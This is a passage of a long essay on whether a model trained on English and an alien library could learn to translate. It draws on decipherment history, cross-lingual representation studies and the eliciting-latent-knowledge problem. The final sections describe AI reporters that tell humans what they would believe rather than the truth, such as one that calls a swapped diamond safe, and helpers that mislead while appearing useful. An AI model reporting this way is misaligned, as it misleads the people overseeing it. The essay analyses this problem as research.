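The part with m shrinks as the learner reads more, halving when the number of sentences quadruples. But the part with α²d doesn't depend on m, so errors might remain even with unlimited sentences. Only more agreement or more facts per word can reduce that part. If agreement drops from 1 to 0.1, keeping it the same size takes a hundred times as many facts per word.

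Surprisingly, a richer language needs less common ground to translate, because every additional fact about a word is another opportunity to catch a wrong translation. The alien library should therefore be easier to translate than recordings of whales, since encyclopaedias and novels contain far more facts per word than we would expect from a simple system of calls.

The "common nonsense" model drops the assumption that sentences have parts. Each text is just an item, and the laws of nature exclude a fraction α of possible texts from both languages. Nobody sensible, human or otherwise, writes "I died 3 times tomorrow". If a wrong translator mistranslates a fraction ε of texts, each text it receives has a chance of roughly αε of coming out as nonsense. The translator avoids nonsense on all m texts with probability of about e^(−αεm). If there are |Θ| candidates, a bad one will probably survive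 by luck unless this probability is below 1/|Θ|. Solving for ε gives an error of around ln |Θ| / (αm). The theorem is

error = O( ln |Θ| / (α min(m, |T|)) ),

where |T| is the number of different sensible texts in the source language. If the language has only a few hundred sensible texts, reading them again and again won't help.

We can apply this to the imagined library. A word-for-word dictionary between two vocabularies of 100,000 words is one of 100,000! candidates, so ln |Θ| is about 1.05 million. Suppose nature rules out one text in a hundred, and we accept one wrong sentence in a hundred. With the constant from the full theorem, the learner needs roughly 63 billion sentences. At 25 tokens per sentence, a library of 13 trillion tokens contains about 500 billion sentences, which would be enough by this calculation. But no two real languages are related word for word, and a more flexible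 translator would have far more candidates to rule out.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested both models on artificial languages. For the knowledge graphs, they used ten English words, with a 50% chance of a fact connecting any word to any other, and tried every possible translator. The error fell as agreement rose and, with agreement fixed at 0.5, as the number of source words grew from one to ten. For the nonsense model, they made 100,000 source sentences and 100,000 random translators, and the error fell as they increased the share of nonsense. These experiments confirm that the mathematics works as expected, but they don't test whether real languages are like the models.

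### The assumption of a correct translator

Both theorems assume that a correct translator exists and is among the candidates, and that English can express everything in the source language. Someone persuaded by Quine would deny that any fact makes one translator correct, and someone persuaded by Kuhn would doubt that English has an equivalent for every sentence. The theory allows a description where English has no equivalent, like the mermaid's remark about echolocation. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest putting an explanation before the translations. If whales measured time in naps, explaining this once at the start would make "I just dove for 6 naps" both plausible and clear. Goldwasser and colleagues list languages that only partly overlap as a problem for future work.

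The prior may be a bigger difficulty. Biologists know where sperm whales live and what they eat, which helps a language model guess what they might talk about. We know almost nothing about the aliens' lives. Suppose an Alienese diary says, correctly translated, "My parent divided last spring and I miss them both." A prior based on human text will assign a higher probability to "My parents divorced last spring and I miss them both," because it is closer to what humans write. To correct this, the model would have to learn from the rest of the library that the aliens reproduce by splitting in two, but it would have to translate some biology first.

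In a version of the theory that lets translations lose information, a learner that chooses translations only for their plausibility could translate every text as "Hello". Requiring translations to preserve differences between the texts prevents this. Less obvious errors might survive, and Goldwasser and colleagues mention that two beings could talk through a wrong translator and both find the conversation natural. Checking whether translated passages make more sense in their original order than when shuffled can expose some bad translators, but not one that swaps two words consistently.

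The theorems also don't provide a practical method. They show what a learner could find if it could compare every possible translator. A computer can check all 10! (about 3.6 million) translators for a ten-word vocabulary, but not all 100,000! for a vocabulary of 100,000 words. Practical programs have to start from a guess and improve it, as the ones that failed on Finnish did.

### Words that can change places

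Two ordinary words are interchangeable if swapping them leaves all the known facts true. Suppose the English texts contain four facts about the sea: sharks eat salmon, sharks eat mackerel, salmon eat shrimp, and mackerel eat shrimp. A decoder has already found the Alienese word for "eat" and reads that gorls eat pims, gorls eat tavos, pims eat shens, and tavos eat shens. Of the 24 ways to match the animals, two fit:

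| Alienese word | One dictionary | The other dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| gorl | shark | shark |
| pim | salmon | mackerel |
| tavo | mackerel | salmon |
| shen | shrimp | shrimp |

A million more books that repeat the same four facts won't show which translation is right. One more fact could, such as that salmon swim up rivers to breed, if the Alienese texts say the same about pims or tavos. This swap uses plain English, unlike Putnam's permutations, which need contrived meanings for words like "glows".

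A near-symmetry is a swap that leaves almost all the facts true. The few facts that differ can identify the right dictionary if both languages agree on them, but aliens may live among different fish or hold mistaken beliefs. A richer language can make up for weak agreement by supplying more of these facts. Suppose each one independently has a 60% chance of favouring the correct dictionary and otherwise favours the wrong one. A decoder that goes with the majority will be right about 65% of the time with three facts and about 98% of the time with 101.

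The random graphs in the theory probably make the problem look easier than it is. In a large random graph with enough arrows, almost every point has its own pattern of connections, so symmetries are rare. Real vocabularies contain many groups of words with similar uses, such as the names of weekdays, colours and fish. Even between human languages, words that appear in similar contexts cause translation errors. For example, when Conneau and colleagues translated Esperanto word by word, "mi" ("I") became "sorry".

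Goldwasser and colleagues call a wrong translator a γ-plausible ambiguity if at most a fraction γ of its translations are impossible according to the prior. Their example is a translator that swaps "left" and "right". More text makes it possible to rule out wrong translators with a smaller fraction of impossible translations, but no amount of text rules out a swap that never produces an impossible sentence.

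The harm from a mistranslation depends on how someone uses the translation. If hardly anything in the library distinguishes two fish, confusing them will seldom mislead a reader of alien novels. But an edible fungus and a poisonous one might look alike, grow in the same woods, appear in the same stories, and differ only in one sentence of a medical book, and confusing them could poison someone who relied on the translation to choose food.

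### Scripts that people have deciphered, and one they haven't

Linear B shows how much people can learn from a small amount of text without a bilingual document. The script survives mainly on clay tablets from Bronze Age palaces. It has almost 90 common signs, too many for an alphabet and too few for a system with one sign per word, so scholars inferred that most signs stood for syllables. In the 1940s, the American classicist Alice Kober found groups of words with the same beginning and different endings. She concluded that the language was inflected, like Latin, and worked out that certain signs probably shared a consonant or a vowel, without knowing which.

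Michael Ventris extended this into a grid, placing signs that seemed to share a consonant in the same row and signs that seemed to share a vowel in the same column. He guessed that some words found only on Cretan tablets were place names, including Knossos and its harbour Amnisos. Each name gave him sounds for several signs, and he used the grid to work out the sounds of others. The resulting words were Greek, which surprised Ventris, who had expected a language related to Etruscan. A newly published tablet soon confirmed the reading. It listed vessels beside small drawings, and the word spelled "ti-ri-po-de" under Ventris's values stood next to a drawing of a tripod.

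Ventris used only a few tens of thousands of signs, but he had advantages that a reader of Alienese would lack. He could recognise Greek when it appeared, he knew the names of Cretan towns, and the tablets included drawings. The scribes also kept accounts of sheep, grain and jars, which archaeologists understand.

Linear A, an older script from Crete, is still undeciphered. Many of its signs resemble those of Linear B, so scholars can pronounce much of it approximately, but the words don't clearly belong to any known language. Scholars agree on the meaning of only a few words, including "ku-ro", which stands at the end of lists beside a number that is often the sum of the numbers above it, so it must mean something like "total". This is good evidence that arithmetic can identify a word in a language nobody understands. Scholars have found it very hard to get further, because knowing the word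 for "total" is little help in working out what the scribes were counting.

All known Linear A texts together contain roughly 7,400 signs, and most are short lists or formulas. The alien library would have nearly two billion times as many tokens, including textbooks, arguments and stories, so the failure to decipher Linear A is weak evidence about what that much text could reveal. The success with Linear B is also weak evidence, because its decipherers had a known related language and familiar subjects such as sheep-keeping, which the alien library would lack. No deciphered script shows whether unlimited text is enough when reader and writer share no history.

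### How little data a strong reasoner might need

In *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues that people greatly underestimate how much a powerful mind could infer from limited data. His story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale. Stars begin to flicker once per second in a pattern visible only from Earth. After a month and a half, the flickering has delivered 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte, and people study the pattern for ten years.

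The physicists notice that neighbouring groups of 32 bits are similar and that the pattern roughly repeats every 512 groups, so they arrange the bits as a grid. They narrow the explanations to two theories, one that the grid is a picture of objects in a space with five dimensions, and the other that it is the state of a simple computer program. A second grid arrives ten years later, and it is consistent with the objects having moved slightly but not with the computer program. The physicists then work out laws of motion for a universe they have never seen. To avoid fitting their theories to accidents in the data, they give some of their best students only the first 32 rows of a grid, and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

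Yudkowsky concludes that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple on a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. In theory, each bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so a few million bits could in principle single out one theory among an astronomical number. By this standard, the 1.5 million bits in a dictionary are a small amount to extract from an enormous library.

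One could object that considering a hypothesis is easier than knowing it is true. Newton's theory fits three frames of an apple as well as general relativity does and is simpler, and Yudkowsky allows that general relativity might not be the leading hypothesis. His ideal reasoner also searches through every hypothesis a computer could represent, which no physical machine can do. The Finnish experiments show that a real program can fall far short of what its data allow.

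The story is also better evidence about learning physics than about learning what words mean. Nearby parts of a picture usually resemble each other, which helps in working out how to arrange them, but there is no such clue to what words mean. When Yudkowsky's aliens finally teach the word "rock", they move objects and make signs with their tentacles while humans watch, but the alien library comes with no such demonstrations.

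A reasoner must also consider the right hypothesis. Language Log's *Alien Encounter at Penn* (2016), a linguist's sketch about a cuttlefish-like visitor, suggests that both alien signals and the way aliens interpret them could fall outside the range we expect from other humans. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner avoids this problem because it considers every computable hypothesis. A model trained on human books might not avoid it, although the Alienese half of its training would force it to predict what aliens write.

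Greater intelligence doesn't help with exact symmetries. *That Alien Message* grants that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. In the fish example, each sentence is as likely if "pim" means salmon as if it means mackerel, so the sentences have no correlation with the answer. Testing predictions on unseen rows, as the students in the story did, wouldn't reveal a wrong choice either, because both dictionaries lead to the same predictions about the Alienese text. An ideal reasoner could only report both possibilities and list the facts about pims that would decide between them.

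## Whether trained models form one set of concepts across languages

Even if a library contained enough facts to settle the meaning of every alien word, a model trained on it could still work as two separate predictors, with one representation of hydrogen from English text, another from Alienese text, and no link between them. Alternatively, the model could have a shared ontology, using a single representation of hydrogen for both languages.

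An engineer with a dictionary could find out whether the model had formed one set of concepts for both languages by giving it a sentence and its translation and comparing the patterns of numbers inside the model. Nobody has a dictionary of Alienese, so the evidence has to come from human languages, invented languages, and separately trained models.

### A cube and a sphere

In 1688 the Irish scientist William Molyneux posed a human version of this problem in a letter to the philosopher John Locke. Suppose a man who was born blind has learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch, and then gains his sight. Could he tell which is which just by looking? Locke agreed with Molyneux that he couldn't. The man can learn about the same cube through sight and touch, much as English and Alienese describe the same hydrogen, but he has never seen and felt a cube at the same time.

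Gottfried Leibniz thought the newly sighted man could work out which object was which by sight, provided someone told him that one was a cube and the other a sphere. A cube has eight corners that can be both seen and felt, and a sphere has none. Locke and Leibniz could both be right, because having one concept of a cube for both sight and touch is different from having two concepts and matching them by their structure.

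In *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt* (2011), Richard Held and colleagues tested this question on five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, within two days of surgery to treat blindness they had had since birth. Each patient examined a shape like a toy building block, then tried to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98% of the time using touch alone and 92% using sight alone. When they felt the first shape and had to choose by sight, they were right only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The patients they retested did much better after only days, without special training.

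The patients therefore couldn't match sight and touch immediately, even though both senses gave them information about the same world, but they could after a few days of ordinary experience. During those days they could watch their own hands as they handled things. This gave them something like parallel data, which the model in the thought experiment never gets.

### Shared features in multilingual models

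A model trained on many human languages shares concepts across them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity in the network that respond to something recognisable. Much the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity for "opposite" with activity for "synonym", the model produced a synonym in each language.

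The sharing was incomplete. The shared features had stronger connections to output in English than to output in other languages, so English served as a kind of default. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, which suggests that sharing increases with scale.

Dumas and colleagues found a similar separation of content from language in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2025). They copied internal activity from one translation prompt into another, and could change the concept the model expressed without changing the language, or the language without changing the concept.

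This is good evidence that a network of this kind can hold a single set of concepts for several languages. It is much weaker evidence that such a set would also cover Alienese, because these models were trained on text full of translations, borrowed words and familiar names.

### Removing the hints

Researchers began to remove these hints around 2020, using BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in missing words. In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K and colleagues (2020) replaced every character in a copy of English with a different symbol, so that it shared no pieces of words with Spanish. A model trained on both languages and then taught a task in the disguised English could still do the task in Spanish, about as well as a model trained with ordinary English. Conneau, Wu and colleagues (2020) similarly found in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained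 Language Models* that this transfer depended little on shared vocabulary and heavily on both languages passing through the same layers of the network.

Disguised English is very different from Alienese, though, because it keeps English grammar and word frequencies, along with everything English writers have in common with Spanish writers.

*Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (Rooryck, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent, less encouraging result from small models trained on 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. In one version of the training text, each document was in a single language. In the other, a language model had translated some of the words or sentences in two thirds of the documents, so these documents mixed languages. The researchers then tested each model on 997 English sentences and their Chinese translations, checking whether each English sentence's representation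 was closest to that of its translation. This was true for 5.5% of sentences when the model trained only on single-language documents, and for 61.4% when it trained in stages, first on mixed words, then on mixed sentences, then on single-language documents. Chance would give 0.1%.

That 5.5% is far below the 92.5% of sentences that Shao and colleagues' model still matched after they filtered out mixed-language documents. Their model was about ten times as large and was trained on far more text, in European languages that share an alphabet. Rooryck and colleagues found that without mixed text, matching failed for the language pairs written in different scripts. Alienese, like Chinese, has a different script, but it comes with far more text, so neither study predicts the outcome very well.

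When Rooryck and colleagues replaced words with random foreign ones, the representations didn't align in the same way as when they mixed in correct translations. Mixing in correct translations also improved the alignment of words that never appeared in mixed text, and the alignment of sentences lasted through a final stage of training on separate documents. A decoder who had identified some anchors, such as the numerals and the chemical elements, might therefore mix them into the training text and hope that other words would align too. But the mixed text in the experiment contained many thousands of correct translations of ordinary words, and a short list of anchors might have a much smaller effect.

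Small models show little sign that limited capacity pushes a network towards a shared representation. Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026), in *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, trained models of 124 million parameters on 50 million words of English and 50 million of Spanish. The models did about as well in English as models trained on only the English half, even when the researchers shuffled the Spanish so that it no longer made sense. If a network can take in meaningless text without getting worse at English, it has little need to save capacity by merging two real languages. A model trained on trillions of tokens might have less spare capacity.

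### Models that learned separately

Other researchers have looked for common structure in networks trained separately. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as models become more capable, they converge on one statistical model of reality, whatever their design and whether they learn from text or images. The main evidence came from images with captions. For each image, Huh and colleagues listed its nearest neighbours according to a vision model and the nearest neighbours of its caption according to a language model, then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both lists. The overlap was larger for more capable models.

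Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, made a more demanding test with vec2vec, a program that works on text encoders, which calculate an embedding for a whole passage. Different encoders give the same passage completely different numbers. vec2vec learns to convert one encoder's embeddings into another's from a million passages for each, with no passage in common. It is trained to produce embeddings that a second program can't distinguish from genuine ones, to recover the original embedding after converting it there and back, and to keep passages about as similar to each other as they were before.

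Jha and colleagues measured the method's accuracy by converting the embedding of a new passage and checking whether the correct embedding, out of 8,192, was the closest. It was between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair of encoders. Some of these results mean little, because three of the encoders were built from the same earlier model and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without conversion. But the range was the same for the other pairs, whose embeddings almost never matched without conversion. The method was less reliable on unfamiliar text, and accuracy for one pair fell to 1% on medical records. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it from several starting points and kept the best result.

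*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) showed that a much simpler conversion, close to a rotation, works about as well or better with 60,000 passages instead of two million. Dar's program sorts each encoder's passages into clusters, then matches clusters between the encoders by how similar each one is to the others from its own encoder. He reasoned that the clusters represent themes that recur in both sets of text, and he drew both sets from the same source.

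The alien library offers no such guarantee. All the encoders in these experiments learned from human text, and Jha and colleagues assumed that anyone using vec2vec knows which language the hidden documents are in. An alien library might have clusters for chemistry and arithmetic that resemble ours, and many others with no English counterpart. The experiments do show that very different networks can organise the same kind of human text so similarly that a program can match them without paired examples.

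Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, studied a case closer to translation by comparing models that had each learned a single language. Their audit found at most 0.1% English in the training text for the eight languages other than English. They used about 4,000 translated sentence pairs to calculate one rotation from each model's representations to another's. On new sentences, the rotation led to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it.

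They then tested whether the second model could use the rotated representations. They ran the English model on a prompt about a country's capital, took its representation of the country, rotated it, and inserted it into the German model in place of a different country. In 85% of cases, this made the inserted country's capital more probable in the German model's answer. The figure was 98% when they inserted a representation from the German model itself, and about 50% when they inserted random numbers. Across five target languages, the rotated representations succeeded 66% to 85% of the time. The measure counts any increase in probability, so a success doesn't necessarily mean that the model changed its answer.

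These models shared no weights, yet they had arranged much of what they knew in corresponding ways. Something similar could happen inside a single model that works as two separate predictors. It would have an English "hydrogen" and an Alienese "hydrogen" in corresponding positions within two different structures, and a rotation would map one structure onto the other. But the method Zhou and colleagues used to find their rotation needed translated sentences, and they didn't try to find one without them. They also found closer agreement between languages with similar syntax, which is a reason for caution about Alienese.

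### A dispute about the measurements

Whether models converge depends on how one measures it, and this came into dispute in 2026. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that unrelated representations score above zero by chance. If one compares each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 others, two unrelated models will agree on about 1% of them. The problem is worse for centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the complete tables of similarities between items and gives 1 for tables that match apart from their scale. Its chance level rises with the number of values in each representation, so larger models can look more alike just because they are larger. Many studies also compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

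Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the data so that images went with the wrong captions. They repeated this many times and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. The trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared when measured by CKA, but remained when measured by comparing neighbours. The models matched in which items they placed close together, but not in how far apart they placed them. Gröger and colleagues proposed that networks converge only on these local relationships, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

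If only neighbourhoods agree, a translator who already knows the alien word for "oxygen" can look nearby for the word for "nitrogen". Finding the first few words would be harder, because that depends on recognising the same overall arrangement in both languages.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction itself can remove the trend. When researchers take the best match over all layers, the chance level they subtract also grows with the effective number of dimensions in the representations. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from each model's features taken separately. When they compared fixed layers instead, in the middle or at the end of the network, CKA still rose with language model size. They concluded that global convergence remains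 an open question.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) thought that earlier comparisons had confused two differences between measures. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore compared models' minimum spanning trees, which are global but ignore exact distances. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Both tree links and neighbours matched more closely among more capable models, but this trend flattened as the researchers required distances to match more exactly. Shi and colleagues replied that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local result.

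Even neighbour overlap depends on the size of the test. According to Shi and colleagues, a study by Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that the overlap collapses when the test has many more items but the number of neighbours stays the same. This is at least partly because the test becomes stricter. Two people may agree on the ten large cities nearest to Paris but disagree on the ten nearest villages. The overlap stayed fairly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of items.

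Usama and Chang (2026) questioned whether similar representations lead to similar reasoning in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 in the earlier layers, before a simple test could detect whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the later layers. Models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern.

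The divergence in later layers need not prevent translation. Translation requires the model to represent what a sentence means, and two models could do that in the same way and then draw different conclusions from it. A control experiment by Usama and Chang raises a more serious problem. Untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. A high CKA can therefore reflect the design of the networks, so showing that they have learned the same thing requires further evidence, such as Zhou and colleagues' inserted countries.

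Models also seem to converge more on things they have read more about. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models and text encoders agree more about common English words than about rare ones. They suggest that models learn which attributes each object has, and that scarce data make what they learn noisy. If so, "water" should align better across languages than the name of an obscure ceremony, even if both languages have a word for the ceremony.

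We can't tell from any of these measures what a representation is about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a certain brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light, we need a reason to say that it represents dogs and not "dogs or badly lit horses". Agreement between two networks wouldn't give us that reason, because both could have the same ambiguous state. Landau and Keren think that researchers need to study how the rest of the network uses the state. A test of Alienese would therefore have to check both how a model's concepts are arranged and how the model uses them.

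### Two invented languages and one small world

A more decisive experiment would use invented languages. Researchers would build a simulated world with places, objects and creatures that act on one another. Two teams that never communicate would each design a language for it, and a program would write millions of texts in each language about different events in that world. The researchers would then train a single model to predict text in both languages. They would know what every word refers to, so they could check whether the model had matched words across the two languages and which kinds of words it had missed. They could also vary the world, the amount of text and the overlap in subject matter.

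Parts of this experiment have been run. In *mOthello* (2024), a model learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, with games written in several invented languages. Training on all the languages together didn't by itself produce a common representation of the game, but it helped to add anchor tokens, which are tokens the languages share. Even with a common representation, what the model learned from further training in one language didn't necessarily carry over to the others.

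Othello may be a particularly difficult world for this purpose, because reflecting every move in a legal game across a diagonal of the board produces another legal game. A record of legal moves alone therefore can't show which of two mirror-image squares a word refers to, though an anchor could.

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, tested the effect of such symmetries directly. Their world was the numbers from 0 to 112, with arithmetic that wraps around so that 112 + 1 = 0. Each of two languages had its own word for every number and operation. They trained small networks to answer arithmetic problems in both languages, with 20 networks for each of several sets of operations.

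A smaller clock with the numbers 0 to 4 shows why the choice of operation matters. Suppose a translator mistakenly doubles every number. Then 3 becomes 1, because 6 wraps around to 1, and 4 becomes 3, because 8 wraps around to 3. So 1 + 3 = 4 becomes 2 + 1 = 3, which is still true. Every other sum also stays true, so addition can't reveal the mistake. Taking the larger of two numbers does reveal it, because "the larger of 1 and 3 is 3" becomes "the larger of 2 and 1 is 1", which is false.

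The network has even more freedom, because it learns a number separately as an input and as an answer. Multiplying every number by k and then adding δ to the inputs and 2δ to the answers also preserves addition:

(ka + δ) + (kb + δ) = k(a + b) + 2δ.

Addition allows 12,656 ways to match the two languages, including the correct one, because k has 112 possible values and δ has 113. Subtraction keeps the answer zero in place, because any number minus itself is zero, but the other answers can still move. Using the "larger of two" operation together with addition leaves only the correct match.

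Riemenschneider and Frank measured alignment in two ways. First, they took the average representation of the same answer in each language and computed the cosine between the two, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Second, they gave the network a sum in one language and checked whether it ranked the correct answer highest among the other language's number words. Guessing would succeed 0.9% of the time.

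| Operations in the training text | Possible matches | Average cosine | Zero named correctly | Other numbers named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12,656 | 0.015 | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| The same addition task twice | 12,656 | 0.003 | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Subtraction | 12,656 | −0.008 | 77.5% | 1.1% |
| Addition and subtraction | 112 | 0.039 | 65.8% | 0.6% |
| Addition and the larger of two | 1 | 0.843 | 27.3% | 12.3% |

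With addition alone, the network formed concepts that were only partly shared between the languages. Both languages used the same part of the network for arithmetic but placed the numbers differently within it. The answers in both varied along nearly the same eight directions out of 128, with an overlap of 0.944 compared with 0.211 for random directions. When the researchers removed the directions they had found using one language, accuracy in the other fell by 98.9 percentage points. However, the network couldn't reliably name any number across the languages, so the overlap alone could mislead an engineer into concluding that the model had a shared ontology.

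The design of the network also made a difference. Riemenschneider and Frank trained more networks on addition, this time with each language using the same values for a number whether it was an input or an answer. This removes the shift by δ, so zero has to stay in place. In 35 of 40 tests, zero was then the most common answer across languages for sums that equal zero, compared with 1 of 40 before.

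The alignment affected whether a task learned in one language transferred to the other. The researchers taught the trained networks, in one language only, to recognise sums that equal 1. When tested in the other language, networks that had learned only addition were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Those that had also learned to pick the larger number were right 77% of the time. For networks trained on addition and subtraction, recognising sums that equal 0 transferred well (81% right), but recognising sums that equal 1 hardly transferred at all (52%).

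These results partly support the optimistic answer. A network can partly align two languages that have no words in common, without any translations, if the facts rule out the wrong matches. But even when only one match was possible, the network named the correct number across languages only about one time in eight, so training made incomplete use of the information. The network had only one layer, and a larger one might do better.

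The real world contains far more relations than this arithmetic, and they should rule out many more wrong matches. But some words will have little to distinguish them, like the two fish that a reader couldn't tell apart using anything in a library. For this reason, Riemenschneider and Frank expect alignment in real models to be uneven, and weaker for things that text seldom mentions.

The two languages in Riemenschneider and Frank's experiment also had advantages that Alienese lacks. Both had words for the same 113 numbers and the same operations, and the network trained on the same selection of sums in each. If two teams had designed the languages separately, one language might have had a word for each number and the other only words for odd, even and "more than fifty". The experiment therefore shows how a network can match concepts that two languages already share, but not what it does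 when their speakers have divided the world differently.

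## Whether the translation can be drawn out by questioning the model

Even if a network has matched the words of two languages internally, an engineer may have no way to read the match in English. One person who replied to cubefox doubted that a model like today's would translate the word for an alien fruit by describing the aliens' whole biosphere. But they thought a sufficiently good model might have that knowledge inside it, and that "repeatedly querying it could draw that out."

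Researchers call it elicitation when they get a model to state what it has learned. This is hard because a model learns to do what its training rewards, and it isn't obvious how to reward a correct translation from a language that no human reads.

### No judge knows Klingon

Christiano described this problem in 2020 using the example of Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*. He imagined a GPT model trained on English and Klingon until it was fluent in both, in a world without bilingual speakers. He thought such a model should in some sense be able to understand a Klingon sentence and express the same idea in English. For a difficult word, he would have accepted an inexact answer, such as that it names a small animal, possibly like a frog, but the model isn't sure. He wanted a training objective that would make the model try its best to translate.

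Back-translation and similar methods didn't satisfy him. As far as he knew, they couldn't produce an explanation that admits uncertainty, and he saw no reason to think they used everything the model had learned.

Models are usually trained to be helpful through human feedback, in which people compare two answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This works when people can tell which answer is better. Someone who knows no Klingon can only tell which of two explanations reads better, so the training would reward confident, fluent English whether or not it was correct. A reply to cubefox suggested training on pairs that people can judge, such as English and Chinese, and hoping that good habits carry over to Alienese. A habit of admitting uncertainty might well carry over, but a model with that habit can still be wrong.

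Another approach is debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge. Ideally, they break their disagreement into smaller questions that the judge can answer. Christiano's example was a dispute over whether "qapla" means "great success" or "minor success". The debaters could quote passages containing the word, but each passage would be weak evidence, so the judge would have to weigh a great many of them. To use any passage, the debaters would also have to agree on what its other words mean, which may be just as hard to settle. The models might also be unable to produce the passages, just as a fluent Spanish speaker can't list the sentences that taught them a particular word.

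Christiano's own proposal used the one thing about a Klingon text that an English speaker can check, which is the word that comes next:

1. While the language model trains, a second model, the helper, learns to explain Klingon phrases in English.
2. A person sees part of a Klingon passage with the helper's explanations and guesses the next word.
3. Training adjusts the helper so that people guess better.
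4. People then use the same helper to judge proposed translations, and their judgements train a translator.

A commenter objected that a helper could improve the guesses without explaining the text correctly. If the passage is a list of fruits and the next word is Klingon for "pineapple", the helper could give the person that word. It could also claim that the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza, which is false but leads to the right guess. Another commenter replied that wrong explanations would usually lead to wrong guesses, though perhaps not often enough. That reply works for random errors, but not for a helper that consistently swaps "left" and "right".

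Christiano knew that prediction alone couldn't select a good helper, since the helper that predicted best might be another copy of the Klingon model. His scheme needed a way to favour some helpers over others before seeing the data, and he had no credible one for complex programs. He called the scheme a "vague hope". In the comments he was more optimistic about translation, where a crude preference for helpers that mostly explain what terms mean might be enough.

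Other commenters suggested simpler methods. One was to ask the model for a complete English–Klingon dictionary. Christiano answered that a person with a Spanish dictionary is still a mediocre translator, and that he would rather have a model that answers questions about meaning. Another was to start a sentence about researchers who had analysed a certain Klingon phrase and concluded roughly what it means, and let the model fill in the meaning. He thought the model would at best predict what human researchers would conclude. If it had learned more about Klingon than any researcher could, nothing in the prompt would lead it to use the extra knowledge. cubefox's prompt is a little better because it describes the translation as accurate, but the model must still predict how an English document containing an accurate translation would continue.

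### Answers that a human would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, put the problem in a more general form. Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a complicated series of actions. If a thief is going to swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, the model may need to represent this to predict the picture, even though the picture looks normal. To learn what the model represents, engineers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in cases that people can't judge.

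At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. For instance, if the predictor records what is at every position in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. In the simple cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. When a fake diamond fools the camera, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

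Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the problem posed by the mismatch between the predictor's ontology and the human one. For Alienese, the simple cases would be passages that human decoders had already worked out using anchors such as numerals and the chemical elements. The table compares the two kinds of reporter on an invented set of passages.

| Alienese passage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
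|---|---|---|
| A worked sum | "Three and four make seven" | "Three and four make seven" |
| A line from a chemistry book | "Water contains hydrogen and oxygen" | "Water contains hydrogen and oxygen" |
| A diary by a being whose parent split in two | "My parent divided last spring" | "My parents divorced last spring" |

Only the diary shows the difference, and no human can supply the correct answer for it.

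Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator, because the predictor has already modelled the situation. But errors in the training answers favour the human simulator, because only the human simulator reproduces them, and human decoders of Alienese would certainly make errors. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* adds that the direct translator may need a much more complex structure than the human simulator, though it also says that predicting what humans think isn't simple, because the reporter must learn to reason as humans do.

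One could try to rule out the human simulator by rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews proposals of this kind and gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state only as a source of random numbers for picking one of the possible worlds that fit what humans can observe. For Alienese, such a reporter would choose an English story that fits everything the decoders had established, then answer every further question from that story, so its answers would be detailed and consistent with each other.

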